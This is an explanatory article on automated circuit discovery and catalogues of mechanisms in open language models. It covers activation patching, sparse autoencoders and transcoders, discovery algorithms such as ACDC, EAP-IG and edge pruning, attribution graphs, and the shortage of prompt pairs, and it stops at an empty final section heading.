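# Automated cataloguing of mechanisms across open AI models

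## What a catalogue of mechanisms contains

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design a language model's training process, but the training itself sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the result. A mechanism is a set of parts inside a model and the way they interact to produce a specified behaviour. Researchers used to look for mechanisms by hand, one behaviour in one model at a time. Automated cataloguing uses programs to find them in many openly released models, at many stages of training, and collects the results in searchable public catalogues, also called atlases.

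Someone auditing a new model before release might want to consult a catalogue of mechanisms. Its usefulness would depend on whether each entry accurately describes the model it names and whether entries for different models can be compared.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable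 next token.

A layer contains two kinds of parts, attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream of one token and writing to the stream of another. An MLP block works on one position at a time, through hidden units called neurons, and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Here, "component" means an attention head or a whole MLP block. Since every component adds its output to the stream, the stream at any point is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. An experimenter can therefore remove or replace one term of the sum and observe the effect downstream.

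### A running example

The correct continuation of the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). It became the standard test case after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs it. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

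Their explanation is a circuit, meaning a subgraph of the model's computation that they claim causes the behaviour. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

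The main tool behind such claims is activation patching, which needs two prompts. The clean prompt shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt resembles it but lacks the information that matters, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which repeats no name and has no single right answer. To test one head, the experimenter

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the head's output,
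2. runs it on the clean prompt with the stored output in place of the head's own,
3. measures how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means the behaviour needed that head. One can also patch the other way, from clean into corrupted, to test whether the head alone restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions noising and denoising, and warn that their results may not mirror each other. If either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, noising them one at a time shows no effect, because the other still produces the behaviour, while denoising finds both. If the behaviour needs both heads, noising finds them, but denoising them one at a time misses them.

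The corrupted prompt also determines what patching can find, since patching only identifies the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two prompts. If the experimenter changes the names but keeps the pattern of repetition, patching finds the parts that represent the names. If the experimenter breaks the repetition, patching finds the parts that detect it.

Ablation, a blunter operation, removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average, so they used averages over prompts with three unrelated names. When they ablated every head outside their circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so 87% of the behaviour remained, a percentage called the circuit's faithfulness.

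Ablating all the name-mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, normally inactive on this task, took over the copying. A small effect under ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part was doing nothing.

### Neurons and learned features

Heads and neurons are built into the architecture, but they match human concepts poorly. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that single-purpose neurons also exist, often in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

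Researchers therefore also use learned features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, learned by an auxiliary network, that is meant to stand for one concept. The best-known auxiliary network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe one version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their SAE takes an activation vector x, computes feature strengths c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Mᵀc. Each row of M is one feature, and together the rows form a large dictionary. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The squared error pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original, and the penalty on c keeps most features at zero on any given token. On IOI prompts, Cunningham and colleagues patched these features in a layer of Pythia-410M. They needed fewer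 patches to reach a given effect on the output than when they used principal components, a standard way to decompose data.

A transcoder is almost the same as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, again through a few active features, so that it can replace the block. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) shows why this suits circuit work. The direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one, at the same token, is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. Only the activity depends on the prompt, so a catalogue could list the dot product once for the whole model. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable,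 which is close to a tie. Cross-layer transcoders also learn to predict contributions to the outputs of later MLP blocks; *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains the difference.

Two papers from 2026 challenged the case for learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, and that neurons gave circuits as sparse as SAE features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly released transcoders and found that in late layers, features aligned with a single neuron make up roughly half of all feature activity, sometimes more. Those features tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained, and most others do not. In the largest transcoder from a sweep of sizes, some 22,000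 of about a million features had a close match in a second training run. Learned features still capture fine detail better than neurons do. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and neurons almost never did.

Anyone with a model's weights can look up a neuron in it. A feature is defined by both the model and a particular dictionary, so a catalogue entry for a feature needs to name the dictionary for readers to identify the feature.

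### What an entry has to record

Catalogue entries have no standard format, but the experiments above show what information a reader would need to check an entry or compare it with another. The table gives this information for the IOI circuit.

| Field | What it should state | The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | The exact weights, with training stage and step | GPT-2 small, as released |
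| Behaviour and dataset | The task, the prompts and the score | IOI, 15 templates, logit difference |
| Unit of analysis | Heads, MLP blocks, neurons, or features of a named dictionary | Attention heads at given token positions |
| Discovery method and settings | The procedure, the corrupted prompts, the thresholds | Path patching (patching restricted to chosen routes) back from the output, against prompts with three unrelated names |
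| Causal evidence | Which interventions, with what effect | 87% of the logit difference survives mean ablation of all other heads |
| Description | What the parts do, in words | Detect the repeated name, suppress it, copy the other |

Identifying a model exactly can take more than its name and a training step. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training, and "step 1000" can refer to more than one checkpoint. Olmo 3, a model described below, went through three stages of base training, and the step count restarted at each stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) therefore lists its checkpoints by stage, with a step 1000 in all three. Names on download sites can also be ambiguous, because an owner can change the files behind them. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) pins every model to the hash of the snapshot it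 used, which is a fingerprint of the exact files. Catalogues could do the same with almost no effort.

The dataset field needs the scoring rule as well as the task name, because a catalogue could otherwise list two different results under "GPT-2 small, IOI". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, with its own prompts and scoring.

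A circuit's size also depends on the unit used to count its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 components and 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, so "a circuit of 50 parts" could mean a fifth of the components or about 0.02% of the neurons. The IOI circuit contains 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small (26 heads), but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position that Wang and colleagues counted. They also left every MLP block running, so their 87% figure covers only attention heads and isn't comparable to the faithfulness of a circuit whose tester ablated the MLP blocks too.

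Experimental settings can change the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their software, CircuitKIT, is the closest to a common entry format. It stores each circuit as a record with the task, the model, the discovery algorithm, the unit, a score for every part and the settings, so that a later program can test or reuse the circuit. It puts faithfulness results in a separate report, and the listed fields do not include a written description.

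*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for causal evidence. Evidence for a circuit should show that its parts are sufficient and necessary, and that the circuit is small, holds on prompts outside the set used to find it, beats a null baseline, and survives a change of random seed. In a test with the paper's own auditing tool, a toy account of the IOI circuit passed most of the checks but failed on stability. *Position* (2026), which audited ten well-known papers in the field, asks authors to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

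### Finding, describing and comparing

A complete entry rests on separate pieces of work, and success at one says little about the others.

Finding a mechanism means locating the parts that matter. The output can be just a list of heads or neurons with scores, and the list can be correct even if nobody knows what those parts do.

Describing a mechanism means saying what each part contributes. Sharkey and colleagues treat the description as a hypothesis that needs its own test. In one automatic test, a language model uses the description to predict where the part will be active. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on the first five features of one dictionary. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, where 1 would be perfect correlation, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Labels like these sound convincing but predict activity poorly. A harder test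 is to predict behaviour that nobody has yet examined. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, then also repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that did so, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that the attack is simple enough for someone to have thought of it without knowing the circuit, but the description did predict its effect.

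Comparing mechanisms across models, unlike the other two jobs, requires deciding which components correspond. Head 9 of layer 9 is a name mover in GPT-2 small, but there is no reason to expect the head at that position in another model to do the same thing, and feature numbers in two separately trained dictionaries are just as arbitrary. Components therefore have to be matched by role, and roles do not always carry over cleanly. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names at all. Differences in architecture can also make a match impossible. In GPT-2, an MLP block reads the residual stream after the heads in its layer have written to it. In the Pythia models, as Dunefsky and colleagues note, the heads and the MLP block in a layer read the same input, so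 a circuit cannot include a connection from a head to the MLP block in its own layer, as it can in GPT-2.

### Open weights, open checkpoints and open data

Cataloguing mechanisms requires access to a model's internals, and "open" models differ widely in how much access they give. An open-weight release provides the finished model, which is enough to find and describe its mechanisms but not to see when they formed or which training text preceded them. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints.

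Pythia, a model suite from the research group EleutherAI, made such studies routine. A model suite is a family of models of several sizes, trained in the same way and released for comparison. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all eight models were trained on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, one at the start and one after every 1,000 training steps, with ten more in the first 512 steps, when a model changes quickly. The next-highest number of checkpoints in the paper's survey was 30. EleutherAI also published a tool that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at any step. The suite contains 2,464 sets of weights,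 too many to analyse by hand.

Pythia's weaknesses are its age and scale. Its models were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its Olmo 3 base models on up to 5.9 trillion. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, built in three stages: pretraining, a shorter "midtraining" on selected data, and an extension to long documents. Ai2 trained the base models further to produce versions that reason step by step, versions that follow instructions, and versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. It released the data and all the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 models have 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the public checkpoints of the 7-billion model run from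 one billion to about four trillion tokens in the main training stage.

There are few alternatives. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which needed closely spaced checkpoints of fairly large models, used OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project. In late November 2026, Ai2 added a suite of five hybrid base models, announced in *Introducing Olmicro*. They are closer to Pythia in size, at 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and also have intermediate checkpoints. An earlier Ai2 hybrid, released in March 2026, mixes attention with linear recurrent layers. A catalogue built around attention heads and MLP blocks would need a new kind of unit for the recurrent layers.

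### From Microscope to automation

The first large public catalogue, OpenAI's Microscope, opened in April 2020 with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight image-recognition networks. According to InfoQ (2020), each network's entry included synthetic images showing what its units respond to, real images that make them fire strongly, and plots of their responses to families of artificial images. The Next Web (2020) quoted the site's stated purpose, "persistent, shared artifacts to facilitate long-term comparative study". OpenAI also wanted to make it easier to check claims such as "this neuron detects cars, and it is built from a wheel detector and a window detector". Researchers could now link to the neuron, so others could look at it immediately and know which of five versions of the network InceptionV1 was under discussion. Microscope's pictures did not test what a neuron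 causes the network to do.

Circuit studies supplied those tests, but the work was slow and done by hand. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and the IOI study followed in 2022. Researchers began automating the work in 2023. Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, a program that searches for circuits by deleting connections. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score descriptions of neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features. Public catalogues for language models, chiefly Neuronpedia, now hold labels made this way. In 2026, CircuitKIT offered thirteen discovery algorithms through one interface. Six had been tested on four model families, while the other seven had been shown to work only on GPT-2 and IOI.

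## How circuits are found automatically

Most of the thirteen algorithms in CircuitKIT are attempts to speed up activation patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had used patching by hand. They chose a behaviour, wrote prompts that show it, and picked a metric, a number that measures how well the model performs it. They decided which parts of the model to treat as units. Then they repeatedly patched those units and removed any that the behaviour did not depend on, which is the only step the algorithms automate.

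### Patching every part in turn

Patching one part of a model takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the model on a prompt. Testing every part exactly therefore takes as many passes per prompt as the model has parts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so it needs 156 passes per prompt, which takes little compute.

A list of important components does not show how they connect, so most algorithms work on edges. An edge links one component to a later one that uses its output. To patch an edge, a program gives the later component the output that the earlier one produced on the corrupted prompt, while every other component still receives the original output. Researchers often treat each attention head as having three separate inputs, two that determine where the head attends and one that determines what it copies.

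*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports about 3.9 million in CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. A larger model has more edges to test and each pass takes longer, so exact patching quickly becomes impractical.

### Greedy pruning with ACDC

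Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), removes edges one at a time for as long as the output stays nearly the same. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start from the complete graph and visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace each edge's activation with the stored one.
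4. If the output hardly changes, keep the replacement, which removes the edge from the circuit. Otherwise undo it.

To decide whether the output has changed, ACDC uses the KL divergence D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. If G is the full model, H is the graph that remains so far and e is the edge under test, ACDC removes e when

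D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

The researcher picks the tolerance τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller circuit. Because τ limits the loss from each removal and not the total loss, thousands of small losses can add up to a large one.

ACDC tests each edge with all the earlier removals still in place. This helps when either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, because once ACDC has removed the first, the second becomes essential and stays. However, the order of testing can decide which of the two ends up in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues note that the order changed their results in one experiment.

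ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well on indirect object identification (IOI), where some heads in the circuit lower the score of the correct name. ACDC missed these heads when the metric was logit difference, because removing them improves that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only when τ was very small.

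ACDC is also slow because it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. In a comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, it took more than five hours on 200 IOI examples in GPT-2 small.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the separate tests with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of the metric at some point in the model is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation there changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives a rough prediction of what a patch would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and named the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

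s(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ∂M/∂z_v

Here z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∂M/∂z_v is the gradient of the metric M with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. A positive score predicts that the patch would lower the metric. EAP scores all edges at once using a clean forward pass, a corrupted forward pass and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

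The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations, which is often untrue. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores matched weakly, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be perfect), and EAP overstated the effects by a factor of about two. EAP also fails if the metric is KL divergence from the unpatched model. On the clean prompt that divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

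Patching a unit can change the metric even when the gradient is 0. Suppose a unit has the value x = 2 on the clean prompt and x = 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. Patching the unit lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so EAP's score is 2 × 0 = 0, and EAP would discard a unit that the whole behaviour depends on.

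Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's remedy, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the right answer. In practice the program approximates the average with m steps:

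s(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂z_v, for k = 1 to m

Without subscripts, z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that represent their tokens at the model's input. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. In the example, five steps would sample the slope at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Two of the five slopes are 1, so the score would be 0.8, close enough to keep the unit. With m = 1, EAP-IG is the same as EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, since the divergence is no longer at its minimum on a blend of two prompts.

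In a real model, unlike in the example, the average gradient doesn't give the exact effect of patching one edge, because EAP-IG blends the prompts at the input and every part of the model changes together. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the size of individual effects better than EAP. But its scores correlated better with the exact effects (above 0.8 on every task), and it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges.

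That was enough to make a large difference on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task requires, but EAP missed it. The program then discarded components with no remaining connection to the input, which left EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty.

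The average can be rough. Three steps worked about as well as five, and on five of the six tasks, averaging only the gradients at the two endpoints, the clean and corrupted prompts, was enough.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps EAP's multiplication but replaces the gradient with a steadier quantity. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes this quantity from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that traces a network's output back to its input by fixed rules. The rules treat certain changing quantities as constants. For example, an MLP neuron typically multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and RelP holds that factor at its current value. It also fixes each head's attention pattern and the scaling that keeps activations at a standard size.

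In the example above, the same idea would write min(x, 1) as x times a factor, which is 0.5 at x = 2. Holding the factor fixed gives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is again correct, although the score would not be exact if the corrupted value were not 0.

RelP requires the same computation as EAP, two forward passes and one backward pass, and the same pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. On 100 IOI pairs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates for the MLP blocks had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. The gains for attention heads were smaller. RelP's main assumption is that the chosen rules suit the model, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose them for each architecture.

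### Learned masks

Edge pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, trains the circuit as a whole. Each edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. A mask of 1 passes the clean activation to the receiver, a mask of 0 passes the corrupted one, and a value in between passes a mixture. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to keep the output close to the full model's while setting as many masks as possible to 0. The program then rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. Because the masks change together, training can account for edges that matter only in combination, which EAP does not do. Edge pruning relies on the assumption that a circuit found with masks between 0 and 1 will still work after rounding.

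The method needs prompt pairs, and it uses a lot of memory because each component has its own version of the residual stream. Its running time hardly depends on the number of examples, though. The table gives Bhaskar and colleagues' running times in seconds for IOI in GPT-2 small, on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 | 40,759 | Too slow to run |
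| EAP | 21 | 43 | 12,260 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 | 2,931 | 3,042 |

The circuits from edge pruning also matched the full model's output much more closely than EAP's did. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 such processors to apply edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B on logic problems such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". A circuit of 1,041 edges, about 0.03% of the total, got 79% of the answers right, against 82% for the whole model. They examined only a small region of the circuit by hand, and acknowledge that even one this sparse is hard to explain.

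*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses noise instead of corrupted prompts. It replaces a component's activation h with λh + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is random noise with the same mean and spread as the component's activations over a batch of prompts. Training adjusts λ to add as much noise as possible without changing the model's output. If λ stays near 1, the model needs that component. CircuitKIT's version trains for 1,000 rounds by default, according to Seth and colleagues, so it is far slower than taking a few gradients. The method also assumes that adding noise to a component is a fair substitute for removing it. On the Greater-Than task with small circuits, IBCircuit did worse than ACDC, perhaps because the task has many correct answers rather than a single target token.

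IBCircuit still needs a contrast between prompts to some extent. The noise has the batch's average, so it erases what differs between the prompts in the batch and preserves what they share. The choice of batch therefore helps determine what is erased, as the choice of corrupted prompt does in patching.

### Contextual decomposition

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) find circuits with contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T). CD-T splits an activation into a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ, and calculates how much of β reaches a later component or the output. It uses no gradients or training. The algorithm keeps the components that contribute most to the output, looks for the earlier components that contribute most to those, and continues backwards.

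Steps that only multiply by fixed weights are easy to split, because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. Attention is harder, because it multiplies activations by one another. The product (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) contains β₁β₂ and three other terms, and CD-T counts only β₁β₂ as relevant. The sums are exact, but where to put the mixed terms is a convention, and another convention would give different scores.

Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T runs in seconds where ACDC often takes hours, and that its results are stable with 10 to 100 examples. It can also score a head separately at each token position, which in ACDC would multiply the number of tests. CD-T needs no hand-made corrupted prompts, but the researcher still has to choose a set of prompts, because the relevant part of an activation is usually its deviation from an average over that set.

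### From scores to a circuit

ACDC and edge pruning return a circuit directly, but EAP, EAP-IG and RelP return a list of edge scores. The simplest way to turn the list into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the highest scores. However, some of those edges will be useless. An edge into a component whose output goes unused has no effect, and an edge out of a component whose inputs are all corrupted carries no information about the clean prompt.

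Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by starting with only the output and adding edges one at a time. At each step, their program adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, together with the component that edge comes from. The program ignores the sign of the scores, so the circuit can include parts that work against the correct answer. Using only positive scores would give a circuit that performs better but describes the model less accurately.

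The researcher then has to choose n. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 edges to 1,000, and up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit worked. They ran each circuit with every other edge corrupted and measured its faithfulness as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the metric, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted prompts. For comparisons between tasks they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On their IOI prompts, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit had to reach about 3.23 to qualify.

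In larger models, measuring faithfulness took longer than computing EAP scores, so speeding up EAP further would save little time in a pipeline that covers many models. Combining methods can save more. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then using ACDC on the edges that remain.

The 85% threshold is a convention. Another researcher could reasonably choose 80% or 95% and publish a circuit of a different size from the same scores. Readers can apply their own threshold only if the catalogue stores every edge's score, as Hanna and colleagues recommend, and not just the finished circuit.

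### Attribution graphs

All these methods can find a set of heads and MLP blocks without showing what information passes between them. Attribution graphs try to show this by using learned features as the units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced them, using an 18-layer language model. The method builds each graph in stages, for a single prompt.

The program swaps each MLP block for a transcoder. Transcoders only approximate the blocks they replace, so the program adds an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that the resulting model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the prompt being analysed, because the error terms are different for every input.

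The program then freezes the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that normalise activations, at their values for this prompt. This makes the connections between features linear, so the influences on a feature add up.

**Tracing.** The graph has a node for each input token, each active feature at each position, each error term and each likely next token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applied the method to Google's Gemma-3-4B, gives the influence of a source s on a target t as

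A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source. To get w, the program takes the direction in which the source writes, carries it through the frozen attention heads, and takes its dot product with the direction that the target reads. For two features at the same token, Dunefsky and colleagues' simpler dot product was the same on every prompt. Here w also depends on where the heads attend, so it applies to one prompt only. One backward pass from a target gives the influence of everything before it.

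**Pruning.** The full graph is too dense to read. The user sets the share of total influence to keep, for example 80% for nodes and 95% for edges, and the program drops the rest.

The researcher tests the graph by changing a feature and checking whether the output responds as the graph predicts. In Gemma-2-2B's graph for "The keys on the cabinet", one feature appears to respond at the end of plural subjects. If that feature drives the prediction of "are", turning it off should make "are" less likely. The test matters because the graph describes a model with frozen attention patterns, and in the real model changing one feature can also shift those patterns.

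In May 2025 a group in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for all this. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that it handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. The user supplies a single prompt, with no dataset or metric. By default the library explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. Longer prompts activate more features, so users may need to cap the number. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the 7,500 most influential.

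The library leaves out the most resource-intensive step, training the transcoders. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint review with researchers from five organisations, report that storing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens would need more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers generate activations in small batches during training. They also report that cross-layer transcoders gave better graphs than ordinary ones on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, but their memory use grows with the square of the number of layers. Cataloguing many checkpoints would require training transcoders for each one, or showing that a single set still fits them all.

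People still do much of the interpretation. They inspect the text that activates each feature, name the feature, and group similar features into "supernodes". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of the grouping, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relies on human experts to derive the final circuits.

### What attribution graphs leave out

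Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the library's release, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. One reason they are partial is that they contain error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to capture and which nobody can interpret. If much of the influence on an output comes from error nodes, the graph may miss an important mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases errors are so common that researchers cannot trace the circuit at all.

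Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also cannot show why a head attends where it does. For some behaviours this is the main thing to explain. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name-mover heads attend. An attribution graph could show the model copying "Mary" to the output, but not why the name-mover heads attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

Each graph also describes a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare graphs to "execution traces", which are records of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, a researcher has to compare graphs from many related prompts. Lindsey and colleagues leave automating this comparison to future work.

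Comparing graphs may still not be enough, because transcoders can break up structure that the model uses. Other research on addition suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show separate features for different combinations of inputs, like the entries of a lookup table. This is because the training objective rewards a transcoder for reproducing the MLP block's output with few active features, but not for preserving the geometry of the representations. A catalogue entry based on such a graph could therefore pass tests on individual prompts and still be misleading about how the model adds.

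### The shortage of prompt pairs

Eleven of CircuitKIT's thirteen algorithms need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and Seth and colleagues call constructing these pairs "the practical bottleneck". They argue that this bottleneck has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Once the pairs are written, EAP takes under half a minute to score GPT-2 small on 200 of them.

The two prompts in a good pair need to line up token by token, because patching swaps activations at matching positions. They should differ only in what matters for the behaviour, and the difference should change the answer, ideally in the next token. The model also has to be able to do the task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov wrote prompts such as "diamonds, and other", which should lead to "gems", and paired them with prompts about another category, such as cars. GPT-2 small performed so poorly on this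 task that only 198 usable prompts remained.

Templates can produce pairs in bulk once a person has decided what to change. CircuitKIT lets users fill a template with their own data, such as a table of questions and answers, and checks the alignment of the resulting pairs automatically. But the choice of what to change determines which mechanism the algorithm finds, and researchers choose differently even on IOI. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov replace the second "John" with a third name, so that no name occurs twice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swap the two names, which leaves a repeated name in the prompt. Bian and colleagues, who needed corrupted prompts to test their circuits, replace both names with arbitrary ones.

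Many behaviours have no natural pair of original and corrupted prompts. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list free-form text, and cases without a known corrupted version, as future work. IBCircuit and CD-T can run without pairs, and attribution graphs need only a prompt, but all three still explain the model's choice of the next token. An auditor may be more interested in a misleading answer several paragraphs long, where no single token is the right one to explain.

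## Tests against known answers and shared benchmarks

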